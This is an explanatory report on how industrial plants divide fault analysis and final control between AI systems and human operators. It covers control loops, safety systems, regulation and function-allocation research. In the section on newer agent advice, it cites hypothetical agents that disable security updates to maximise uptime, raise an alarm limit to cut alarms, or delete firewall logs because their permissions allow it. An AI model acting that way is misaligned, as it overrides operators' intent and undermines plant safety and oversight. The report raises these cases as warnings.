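# Dividing analysis and final control between AI and human operators in industrial plants

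## What runs an industrial plant, and where does AI come in?

Chemical plants, power grids and waterworks run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. Automatic controllers do most of the moment-to-moment work, and people supervise them. AI systems can now connect a plant's measurements with its alarms, procedures and maintenance records, explain what has gone wrong and propose a correction. Many people think AI should stop there and that humans should keep final control of the physical process. Existing controllers already make many decisions without anybody's approval, and judging that position requires knowing what those decisions are.

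### A reactor and one temperature reading

In a small invented plant, a feed pump pushes a liquid reactant into a stirred steel vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat. Cold water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away, and a control valve sets the water flow. A relief valve on top of the vessel opens a path to a catch tank if the pressure gets too high. In a control room across the site, one operator watches this reactor and several other units. The reactor should stay at 90 °C. An alarm sounds at 95 °C, and at 105 °C the plant trips, meaning protective equipment shuts it down automatically.

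A small temperature rise can get out of control in this plant because the reaction's heat can increase faster than the cooling. Many reactions roughly double their rate for every 10 °C, but the flow of heat into the cooling jacket grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the water. With water at 20 °C, a rise from 90 to 100 °C increases the cooling by about 14% (the difference grows from 70 to 80 degrees) but may double the heat released. If nothing else changes, the reactor heats up faster as it gets hotter, which engineers call thermal runaway.

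Now suppose the vessel reaches 92 °C. The sensor's electrical resistance changes as it warms, and a transmitter filters and amplifies that change into a standard signal, as IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains. The signal goes to the controller, a specialised industrial computer. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the rest of the loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The controller works from the measurement and a setpoint, the target value that the loop tries to hold, and sends a command to an actuator, which moves the valve. A common calculation for a loop like this one is proportional-integral control:

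$$u = u_0 + K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt\right)$$

Here $u$ is the valve opening, $u_0$ is its normal value and $e$ is the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The engineer who tunes the loop picks the gain $K$ and the time constant $T_i$. In this example, the normal opening is 40%, the gain is 5 percentage points per degree and the time constant is 5 minutes. At 92 °C, the temperature is 2 degrees above the 90 °C setpoint, so the valve opens by 10 points, to 50%. If the error lasts for a minute, the integral term adds another 2 points, and it keeps adding until the temperature is back at 90 °C. The controller repeats this calculation every fraction of a second, without anyone approving the changes.

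A supervisory system also collects the same reading, along with readings from the rest of the plant, displays it on the operator's screen and stores it in a data archive, which plants call a historian. This system can collect readings much less often than the valve controller does. In one of NIST's examples, a control centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. An AI tool that reads the archive may therefore work from fewer and older readings than the valve controller does.

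### The layers above the valve

Loops like this one make up the plant's regulatory control, the automatic feedback that holds temperature, pressure, flow and level at their setpoints. In modern chemical plants, two further layers usually help choose those setpoints, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). Real-time optimisation works out the most economical operating point, and model predictive control steers the plant towards it. The controller uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond over the coming minutes or hours, finds the best series of moves within the plant's limits, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. On a hot afternoon, it might reduce the feed to the reactor before warmer cooling water raises the vessel's temperature. The regulatory layer carries out each move within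 seconds.

All of this assumes that the plant stays within its design envelope. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that the upper layers respect the plant's constraints only while their process model remains valid. Suppose scale builds up inside the cooling jacket. The controller compensates by opening the valve further, until the valve is fully open and the temperature is still slowly rising. The loop is working correctly but cannot add any more cooling. This is an abnormal situation, which is a disturbance that the regulatory loops cannot correct and that has not yet caused a trip.

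At 95 °C the alarm sounds and the operator has to respond, using commands such as start, stop, change setpoint and switch mode. The alarm gives the temperature but not the cause. Scale in the jacket, a failing water pump, a more concentrated batch of feed or a drifting sensor could each produce that reading, and they call for different actions. Cutting the feed helps with the first three but wastes product if the sensor is drifting. Alhazmi notes that shutting down also has drawbacks, because it loses production and puts the plant through shutdown and start-up, the phases in which process-safety incidents concentrate.

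If the operator does nothing or does the wrong thing, the safety instrumented system acts at 105 °C. This system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement reaches a limit. In the example plant, it shuts off the feed and opens an emergency water line. According to NIST, such systems are often independent of the basic control system, so that a failure in the control system does not disable the protection, although some newer designs let the two communicate or combine them in one product. The relief valve backs up the safety system and contains no computer. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring.

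Fixed logic already makes the fastest protective decisions without a person. Engineers chose the 105 °C limit in advance, and the logic applies it. In its guide, NIST calls human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations, but it also warns that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, so automatic controllers may be necessary. Whether a person or an automatic controller handles a given hazard depends largely on the process safety time, which is the interval between a dangerous failure and the harmful event if nothing intervenes.

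### Where AI sits, and what kind

Engineers often describe a plant's devices and networks with the Purdue Model, a stack of levels from the sensors at the bottom to the company's business network at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts established and potential uses of AI by their level in this model. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote the guidance with eight partner agencies from seven countries.

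| Purdue level | In the example plant | AI uses that CISA gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature sensor, cooling valve, feed pump | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that runs the cooling loop | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screens and alarms for the reactor | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators |
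| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archive, production management | Predictive maintenance; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Company offices and planning systems | Workflow optimisation, including with LLMs and AI agents; analysis of plant and office data together, including for threats |

CISA adds that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly using data exported from the plant. This describes common practice, and some research already goes beyond it. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing work by what the AI does: estimating the state of the process, computing control actions, or helping engineers write control programs and trace faults.

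The word "AI" covers very different tools, as the cooling jacket coated with scale shows. A statistical model fits a type of formula that an analyst has chosen, such as a straight line relating valve opening to heat removed, and flags when new measurements move away from that line. A machine learning model learns patterns from past data without a formula chosen in advance. It might recognise fouling from a combination of ten measurements that no engineer had thought to relate. A large language model (LLM) generates text, so it can read the alarm list, maintenance log and operating procedure and write a diagnosis with a proposed action. An AI agent can choose and start actions through software tools. It could search the archive by itself, run a simulation and, if it had permission, change the feed setpoint.

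CISA's definition of AI includes systems that do not learn, such as ladder logic (the rule-based programming common in plant controllers) and some safety instrumented systems. By that definition, AI has run plants for decades. The current dispute is about systems that learn from data, especially LLMs and the agents engineers build on them.

### Why an LLM can answer the same question differently

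An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ is called temperature, though it has nothing to do with heat. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high value spreads it out. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

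Suppose the model is explaining the 95 °C alarm and has written "the most likely cause is a". The next token has a 48% probability of being "fouled" and a 45% probability of being "faulty". Drawing "fouled" leads the model to diagnose a fouled jacket, while drawing "faulty" leads it to diagnose a faulty sensor, because it computes each token from the text before it. In an agent, the draw can also change which actions follow. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace how software turns the model's text into a tool call, which returns an observation that changes the next prompt. In one run, the agent would search the maintenance log for the jacket, while in the other it would request a sensor calibration.

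At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, which removes the random draw, but some variation remains. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digits, and a service that batches requests may add in a different order from one that handles each request alone. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a last-digit difference can change which one ranks first, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The chips themselves are consistent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results identical to the last bit. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured variation at temperature zero on two small, older models and found that gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs roughly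 a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.

The variation is partly a choice. Hydari and Iqbal show that a model call becomes fully reproducible when the model, its input, the decoding method, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment are all fixed. A plant could control much of this if it hosted its own model, but usually not if it rented one from a cloud service.

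### What "deterministic control" means

Deterministic control uses fixed logic that gives the same output for the same inputs and state, within a known time. The cooling loop is an example. Its state includes the integral term, which accumulates past errors, so 92 °C can produce a valve opening of 50% at one moment and 52% a minute later, and an engineer can predict both. A valve command that arrives late is wrong even if its value is correct, which is why IBM also applies the term "deterministic" to plant networks that deliver messages with minimal delay and little variation in that delay.

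A perfectly reproducible LLM would meet only part of this definition, because its response time would still vary. Repeatability on identical inputs is also less useful in a plant than it sounds, since noisy sensors hardly ever deliver identical inputs twice. For the cooling loop, an engineer can say that a reading 0.1 °C higher opens the valve half a point further. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an LLM's diagnosis, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* found that variation increased markedly when the inputs changed slightly. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correct output, since a controller with a badly chosen gain will make the same mistake every time.

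People are not deterministic. Two operators looking at the same screen may act differently, and the same operator may act differently at three in the morning than at three in the afternoon. A phrase such as "humans keep deterministic control" can therefore sensibly mean that people hold authority over fixed logic, but not that the people themselves are deterministic. They set the logic's targets, switch its modes and approve changes to its program, and the logic carries out the action.

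Alhazmi reports that language models are excluded from authority because they are considered too stochastic, meaning too variable, to rely on in or above a safety-critical loop. That objection is strong inside the loop but weaker above it, because the operator who sits there now is variable too, and the same loops and trips would stay in place underneath an AI. Comparing an AI with an operator in that position has to depend on how often each is wrong, in what way, and whether anybody notices in time.

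Fixed logic can also stand between an AI and the equipment. In Liu and colleagues' proposed design, AI agents write the control application and deterministic logic runs it. If the running application uses an AI output, the logic specifies when to accept that output, how long to wait for it, and what to do if it arrives late or makes no sense.

Every control decision in the plant, by a person or a machine, follows four steps: detect, interpret, decide and act. The cooling loop completes them in a fraction of a second for one measurement and one valve, and needs no interpretation on the spot because an engineer did that work in advance. When the jacket fouls, the steps happen separately. Alarm software detects the 95 °C, but someone has to interpret it as scale rather than a bad sensor, then decide to cut the feed by a fifth and keep the plant running. The action is only a new setpoint for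 the feed controller. Alhazmi finds that language models have so far worked mostly outside the feedback loop, for instance diagnosing faults without authority to act, which puts them at the interpretation step. The disagreement is over how many of the later steps an AI may take before a person has to agree.

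## Who says humans should keep final control, and what do they ask for?

CISA and its partner agencies backed a version of this position in their 3 December 2025 guidance on AI in OT. That guidance is advisory, while the binding or certifiable rules come from safety standards, the EU's AI Act, and the regulators of nuclear plants and power grids.

"Human control" can mean three things in these texts. Suppose an AI finds that scale has built up in the reactor's cooling jacket and concludes that the plant should cut the feed by a fifth. A rule that requires approval keeps the feed where it is until the operator accepts the change. A rule that requires the ability to intervene lets the AI change the feed itself, but the operator must be able to see the change, reverse it and switch the AI off. A rule that requires only accountability makes the company answer for the result, whether a person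 or the AI changed the feed. If the operator is busy with another unit for ten minutes, the first rule blocks any feed change during that time, good or bad, while the other two allow it.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. By safety they mean physical safety, not cybersecurity. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer. An LLM should therefore not decide whether the reactor trips at 105 °C. It's less clear whether the statement covers the feed cut at 95 °C, which is a production decision unless the trip fails, when it becomes a safety decision.

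The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action before it takes effect. They cite safety and latency, since an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. They hold humans responsible for functional safety, even where an AI acts alone. In their view, AI is another of the tools that people make to keep a plant safe.

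How a person should be involved depends on whether the AI is passive or active. A passive system gives advice. The agencies' example is a maintenance tool that can read plant data but not write to the plant, and recommends when to take equipment out of service. Engineers review its recommendations and approve any changes through the plant's existing change management process. In the example plant, the AI might recommend descaling the jacket at the next shutdown, and an engineer would check the evidence before scheduling the work.

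An active system influences control directly, for instance by writing a new feed setpoint. The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The same LLM could be passive in one plant and active in another, depending on what the plant connects it to.

This scheme is poorly suited to urgent advice. An AI that proposes a feed cut at 95 °C counts as passive because it only makes a recommendation, but no change management process will review that recommendation in the few minutes before the trip, so the only check is the operator's own judgement. The agencies expect human oversight to help catch AI errors, but they also warn that people who rely on AI may overlook the same problems it does and lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

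The guidance falls far short of a ban. It is voluntary, and the agencies ask owners to "limit" active control, which is weaker than asking them to avoid it. In its own summary, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) asks for a human in the loop only in critical decisions. A ban would also be hard to reconcile with the small models that CISA lists at controller level. Keeping a known safe state is hard to separate from safety, and a person can hardly approve each output of a model that runs inside a controller.

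The agencies also provide for AI that updates control logic, the program that runs the loops. Such an update goes deeper than a new setpoint because it changes how the controller responds to every later reading. The agencies advise owners to add points at which a person steps in, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. For example, a plant could let an AI retune the gain of the cooling loop during steady running, but require approval if the vessel passes 93 °C, a second temperature sensor disagrees with the first, or the reactor is starting up. Most of the AI's changes would then take effect without individual approval.

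The agencies' other recommendations also assume that some AI will act. Owners should set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control, log the AI's actions under its own identity, and negotiate with vendors over when owners can switch AI features off. The agencies expect vendors to sell increasingly sophisticated devices that use AI to modify control.

### Newer advice on AI agents

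Advice from 2026 is stricter about AI agents. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and the NSA, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

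Read literally, this rules out an agent that changes the feed to a reactor. But the agencies wrote the guidance for IT environments, although its intended readers include critical infrastructure operators. The December guidance on OT allows active AI if people can step in. The two are reasonably compatible for a small predictive model in a controller, because the later guidance mainly addresses LLM-based agents. Neither clearly covers an LLM agent with permission to write setpoints, and a cautious plant would follow the stricter advice.

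Two examples from ASD's ACSC show why the agencies worry about permissions. In one, an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. In a plant, a similar agent might reduce the number of alarms by raising the 95 °C limit. In the other example, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Giving a plant's agent an account that cannot change the alarm limits would be much stronger protection than instructing it not to touch them.

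The six agencies ask for human approval of only some individual actions. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice that a person should approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. In July, ASD (2026) gave the same advice for high-impact or sensitive actions, and advised organisations to begin with low-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. In August, ASD (2026) advised individuals who use agents to have a person review, approve and monitor what the agents do. A plant that follows this advice still has to decide which actions count as high-impact.

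In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten more voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue agents, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, and they do not change the division of authority in a plant.

### Functional-safety standards

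Engineers judge safety instrumented systems against two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Neither is itself a law, but regulators widely treat both as good practice, and independent assessors certify equipment against them.

The standards work with the probability that a safety function fails when the plant needs it. The team that studies a hazard decides how much protection it requires and assigns a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, level 2 means that it fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. The frequency of accidents is then roughly

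$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times P_{\text{fail}}$$

Suppose the reactor reaches 105 °C once in ten years and the trip fails once in 200 demands. Ignoring the relief valve, the reactor runs past its trip about once in 2,000 years. If an AI chooses the feed setpoint badly enough to bring the reactor to 105 °C every two years, the accident rate rises to once in 400 years, even though the trip is unchanged. IEC 61511 requires plant owners to compare the actual number of demands with the number they assumed, so they may have to revisit the safety case because of an AI outside the safety system.

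Putting AI inside the safety function is much harder. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at safety integrity levels 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses the technique anyway has to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. The entry predates LLMs and concerns software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, so it doesn't assess current models. But an LLM is even harder to assess, because nobody has a convincing way to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 100 across every situation it might face in the plant.

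The international standards bodies have begun to fill this gap. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control. The reactor would fall under the third if an AI set its feed and the ordinary 105 °C trip stayed in place. Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that a technical report offers information and good practice but no mandatory requirements. It described ISO/IEC TS 22440 as forthcoming.

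The standards require competent staff to specify the trip function, test it and review any modification before it goes in, but they don't require a person to approve a trip. An AI that could rewrite the trip logic by itself would bypass the review.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include chemical plants, so AI in the example reactor would count as high-risk only by another route, for instance as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs a third-party assessment under EU product law.

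Under Article 14 of the Act, providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it adequately, or to overlook problems the machine fails to flag. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

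Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in AI systems that help run water and electricity supplies. It requires people to approve each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislators could have required similar approval for water and electricity, but they didn't.

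In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to the preamble, AI used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function.

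At a waterworks that doses chlorine, an AI that detects an overdose and stops the pump has a safety function. An AI sold as an optimiser to save chemicals does not, because the provider determines the intended purpose. It may still fall under the rules if it sets the dose directly, because an error could harm the people who drink the water. There is a stronger case that the rules don't cover an AI that only suggests doses to an operator, even if the operator nearly always accepts its suggestions.

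The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to DLA Piper, high-risk AI in critical infrastructure must comply from 2 December 2027. AI that counts as high-risk under product law must comply from 2 August 2028. The European Union also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

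Many installed systems will remain exempt for longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, which could matter for waterworks that a city runs itself. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind any plant. Companies that provide or use AI do have a much lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

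### Nuclear plants and power grids

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada set out shared, non-binding principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They advise developers to consider how serious the consequences of an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. Under this approach, a tool that searches maintenance records needs far less scrutiny than one that adjusts the reactor.

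Older rules, written without AI in mind, are more demanding. Under section 50.54 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power may operate only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI that adjusted such equipment would apparently need that consent, though it is unclear from the text whether one consent could cover a series of adjustments. A presidential order of May 2025 required the commission to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, so a plant would need to check the current wording before relying on this clause.

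Grid rules also focus on the people in the control room. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. PER-003 requires grid operators to staff their real-time positions with certified people, and TOP-001 makes transmission operators responsible for acting to keep their area reliable. Neither requires a person to approve every action. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. A company could give an AI some of this work without breaking the staffing rule, but it would still need certified staff on duty and answer to NERC for the result.

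The table sets out who has to act under each text and which kind of human control it involves.

| Text | Force | Who should or must do what | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, December 2025 | Voluntary | Plant owners limit active AI and add points where people step in | Approval of passive AI's advice; intervention for active AI; accountability for both |
| ASD's ACSC, May 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations keep agents to low-risk tasks | Approval where an error would be costly |
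| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Certifiable | Manufacturers and plant owners demonstrate that safety functions work | Approval of changes to safety logic; accountability |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | No duties | None required |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers design for oversight; users assign competent people | Ability to intervene |
| Three nuclear regulators, 2024 | Advisory | Developers weigh autonomy against the consequences of failure | Varies with the risk |
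| US reactor rules, section 50.54 | Binding | Plant owners reserve the controls for licensed operators | Operator's knowledge and consent |
| NERC standards | Binding | Grid operators staff control rooms with certified people | Ability to intervene; accountability |

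## How do engineers divide work between people and machines?

The rules on human control leave a plant's designers to decide which jobs to give the operator and which to give a machine. Engineers call this function allocation. They have argued about it since the early days of air traffic control, and most of their methods began as attempts to fix earlier ones.

### Comparing people with machines

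In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on the future of air traffic control. It included 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full. According to these statements, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with precise force, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating and doing many things at once.

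Taken literally, the list assigns each job to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. In the example plant, the controller would run the cooling valve and the operator would work out why the 95 °C alarm had sounded.

AI can now do several jobs from the human side of Fitts's list. A model that recognises fouling from ten measurements perceives a pattern, and an LLM can recall a relevant procedure. If AI analyses while people control, machines take over these jobs. People keep judgement, which was already on their side of the list, but they also carry out the action, which mostly wasn't. Supporters of this division therefore need a reason besides performance, such as accountability or the harm a wrong action could do. Fitts and his co-authors expected the list to become outdated, and wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

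In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that if engineers can describe a person's job in the same terms as a machine's, they can build a machine to do it and no longer need the person. He thought that people and machines complement each other, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite. An LLM doesn't fit this contrast, because it is a machine that is flexible and inconsistent.

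Fitts himself later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou defend it as a simple theory of what designers tend to automate, rather than a guide to what they should automate. It explains the cooling loop well, but it can't settle whether a machine should get a job that it does better than a person.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, where a person and a computer often share a task. They defined ten levels for how much of the task the computer does, from nothing to everything. The table applies each level to the 95 °C alarm, using slightly shortened wording from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*.

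| Level | What the computer does | In the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The operator works out a response alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every response to a high temperature |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three: cut the feed, start the spare water pump, check the sensor |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends cutting the feed by a fifth |
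| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the feed falls |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The feed falls after two minutes unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The feed falls and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The operator can look up the cut in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports only the cuts it rates as important |
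| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The operator has no part in the decision |

The scale helps clarify vague claims about human control. A rule that requires a human in the loop allows level 5 but not level 6, where the machine acts unless the operator objects. A rule that requires only that the operator be able to intervene could allow level 6, and perhaps level 7 if the operator can reverse the feed cut in time.

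A scale of automation levels does not tell a designer which level to choose. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation means less human control. He rates the two separately, according to Gao and colleagues. An automatic cooling loop fits his view, because it adjusts the valve without the operator's approval, yet the operator can change its setpoint or switch it to manual at any time.

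### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. Two plants could have the same number even though one automates diagnosis and the other automates its valves. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting) and gives each its own level of automation. These stages closely match detecting, interpreting, deciding and acting in the example plant.

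"AI analyses, people control" means high automation of the first two stages and low automation of the last. It leaves largely open how much to automate deciding, which involves listing the options, ranking them and choosing one. An AI that puts "cut the feed" at the top of the screen has done part of the deciding, even if it cannot operate a valve. An operator in a hurry may never think of an option that the AI leaves out.

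*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It describes a mode called "AI-assisted full human control", in which the AI gathers and combines information "and possibly" selects the decision, while the person carries out the action. The label would cover both an AI that lists four causes of the alarm and an AI that names one action.

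The slogan implies that the operator may reject the AI's advice, but it also leaves unclear whether the AI may block the operator, for instance by preventing someone from raising the feed when its analysis indicates that the jacket is fouled. It doesn't specify what should happen if nobody answers.

Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that designers choose levels of automation by looking first at how the automation affects people's performance, then at how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The effect on people is hard to predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied operators in process-control simulators, agree with a critic of such models that the models should account for teamwork and trust as well as how people process information.

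### One cooling alarm under three allocations

Suppose scale has built up in a reactor's cooling jacket and the cooling valve is fully open. If nothing changes, the reactor will heat from 95 °C to its 105 °C trip point in eight minutes. Cutting the feed will prevent the trip only if it happens within five minutes, because the reactant already in the vessel keeps reacting. The AI diagnoses fouling within seconds. The operator needs three minutes to check that diagnosis against a second temperature sensor, the water flow and the maintenance log, and another half a minute to type in a new feed setpoint.

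| Allocation | Operator is free at once | Operator is busy for the first three minutes | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI explains the causes; operator chooses and enters the action | Feed cut at 3.5 minutes | Feed cut at 6.5 minutes, too late to prevent the trip | Plant trips at 8 minutes |
| AI recommends the cut; operator approves it with one press | Feed cut at 3 minutes | Feed cut at 6 minutes, too late, or at 3 minutes if the operator skips the check | Plant trips at 8 minutes |
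| AI makes the cut after two minutes unless the operator vetoes it | Feed cut at 2 minutes, before the operator can finish checking | Feed cut at 2 minutes | Feed cut at 2 minutes, no trip |

The one-press button saves only the half minute of typing, so the busy operator can prevent the trip only by approving the cut without checking it. The veto prevents the trip in every case, but its two-minute window is too short for even an attentive operator to check the diagnosis. A four-minute window would give an attentive operator enough time to check and would still end before the five-minute deadline.

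If instead the temperature sensor has drifted and the AI is wrong, the safety system doesn't trip because it has its own sensors. An operator's absence then causes no harm in the short run under the first two allocations, but under the veto arrangement the feed is cut unnecessarily.

Whether silence should count as consent depends partly on costs. De Winter and Dodou list expected-value analysis among the methods that came after Fitts, and a simple version works here. Let $p$ be the probability that the cut is needed, $c$ the cost of cutting the feed and $T$ the cost of a trip. If nobody answers, making the cut is cheaper on average when

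$$pT > c$$

If a trip costs 20 times as much as a feed cut, the cut is worth making whenever the AI is more than 5% likely to be right. That low threshold depends on the cut being mild and easy to reverse, so it would not apply to an action that could create a hazard of its own. Someone also has to estimate the probability that the AI is right and the costs of the cut and the trip.

### The operator keeps the hard cases

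All three allocations depend on the operator being able to diagnose a fouled jacket when necessary. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* how automation weakens this ability. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not automate and the job of taking over when the automation fails. These cases are rare and difficult, and the operator has had less practice since the plant was automated.

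Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, described how operators lose skill when they stop practicing. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching automatic control loops may have become inexperienced again. Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

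Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who turns to the reactor only when its alarm sounds has eight minutes to do this before the trip.

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, according to studies Bainbridge cited. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the automation, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. While the cooling loop compensates for scale, the temperature display stays at 90 °C, so the operator gets no warning.

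She was writing about controllers that left most diagnosis to people, but AI can now do much of that too. If four operators share 40 cooling problems a year, each diagnoses ten. If an AI diagnoses 38 of the 40, each operator diagnoses one unaided about once every two years. The two left each year are likely to be the ones the AI found hardest.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She argued that if an operator only passes the computer's instructions on to the equipment, the computer could do so more reliably itself. This is a strong objection to one-press approval, which adds protection only if the operator can sometimes tell that the AI is wrong.

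Her remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift and regular simulator practice. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching operators general strategies. But she favoured automatic shutdown where it was simple and cheap, and she considered a reliable automatic response necessary for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

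De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report had already urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over from them. Bainbridge's paper mainly argues from earlier studies, many of them from aviation. It gives good reasons to expect operators to lose skill, but it gives no figure for how quickly this would happen in a plant that uses AI for diagnosis.

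### Automation changes the job

Even a designer who protects the operator's skills may be wrong about what the operator will be doing in a year. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject methods that treat automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over one task and the rest of the work stays the same. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for Fitts's list.) They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They prefer to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

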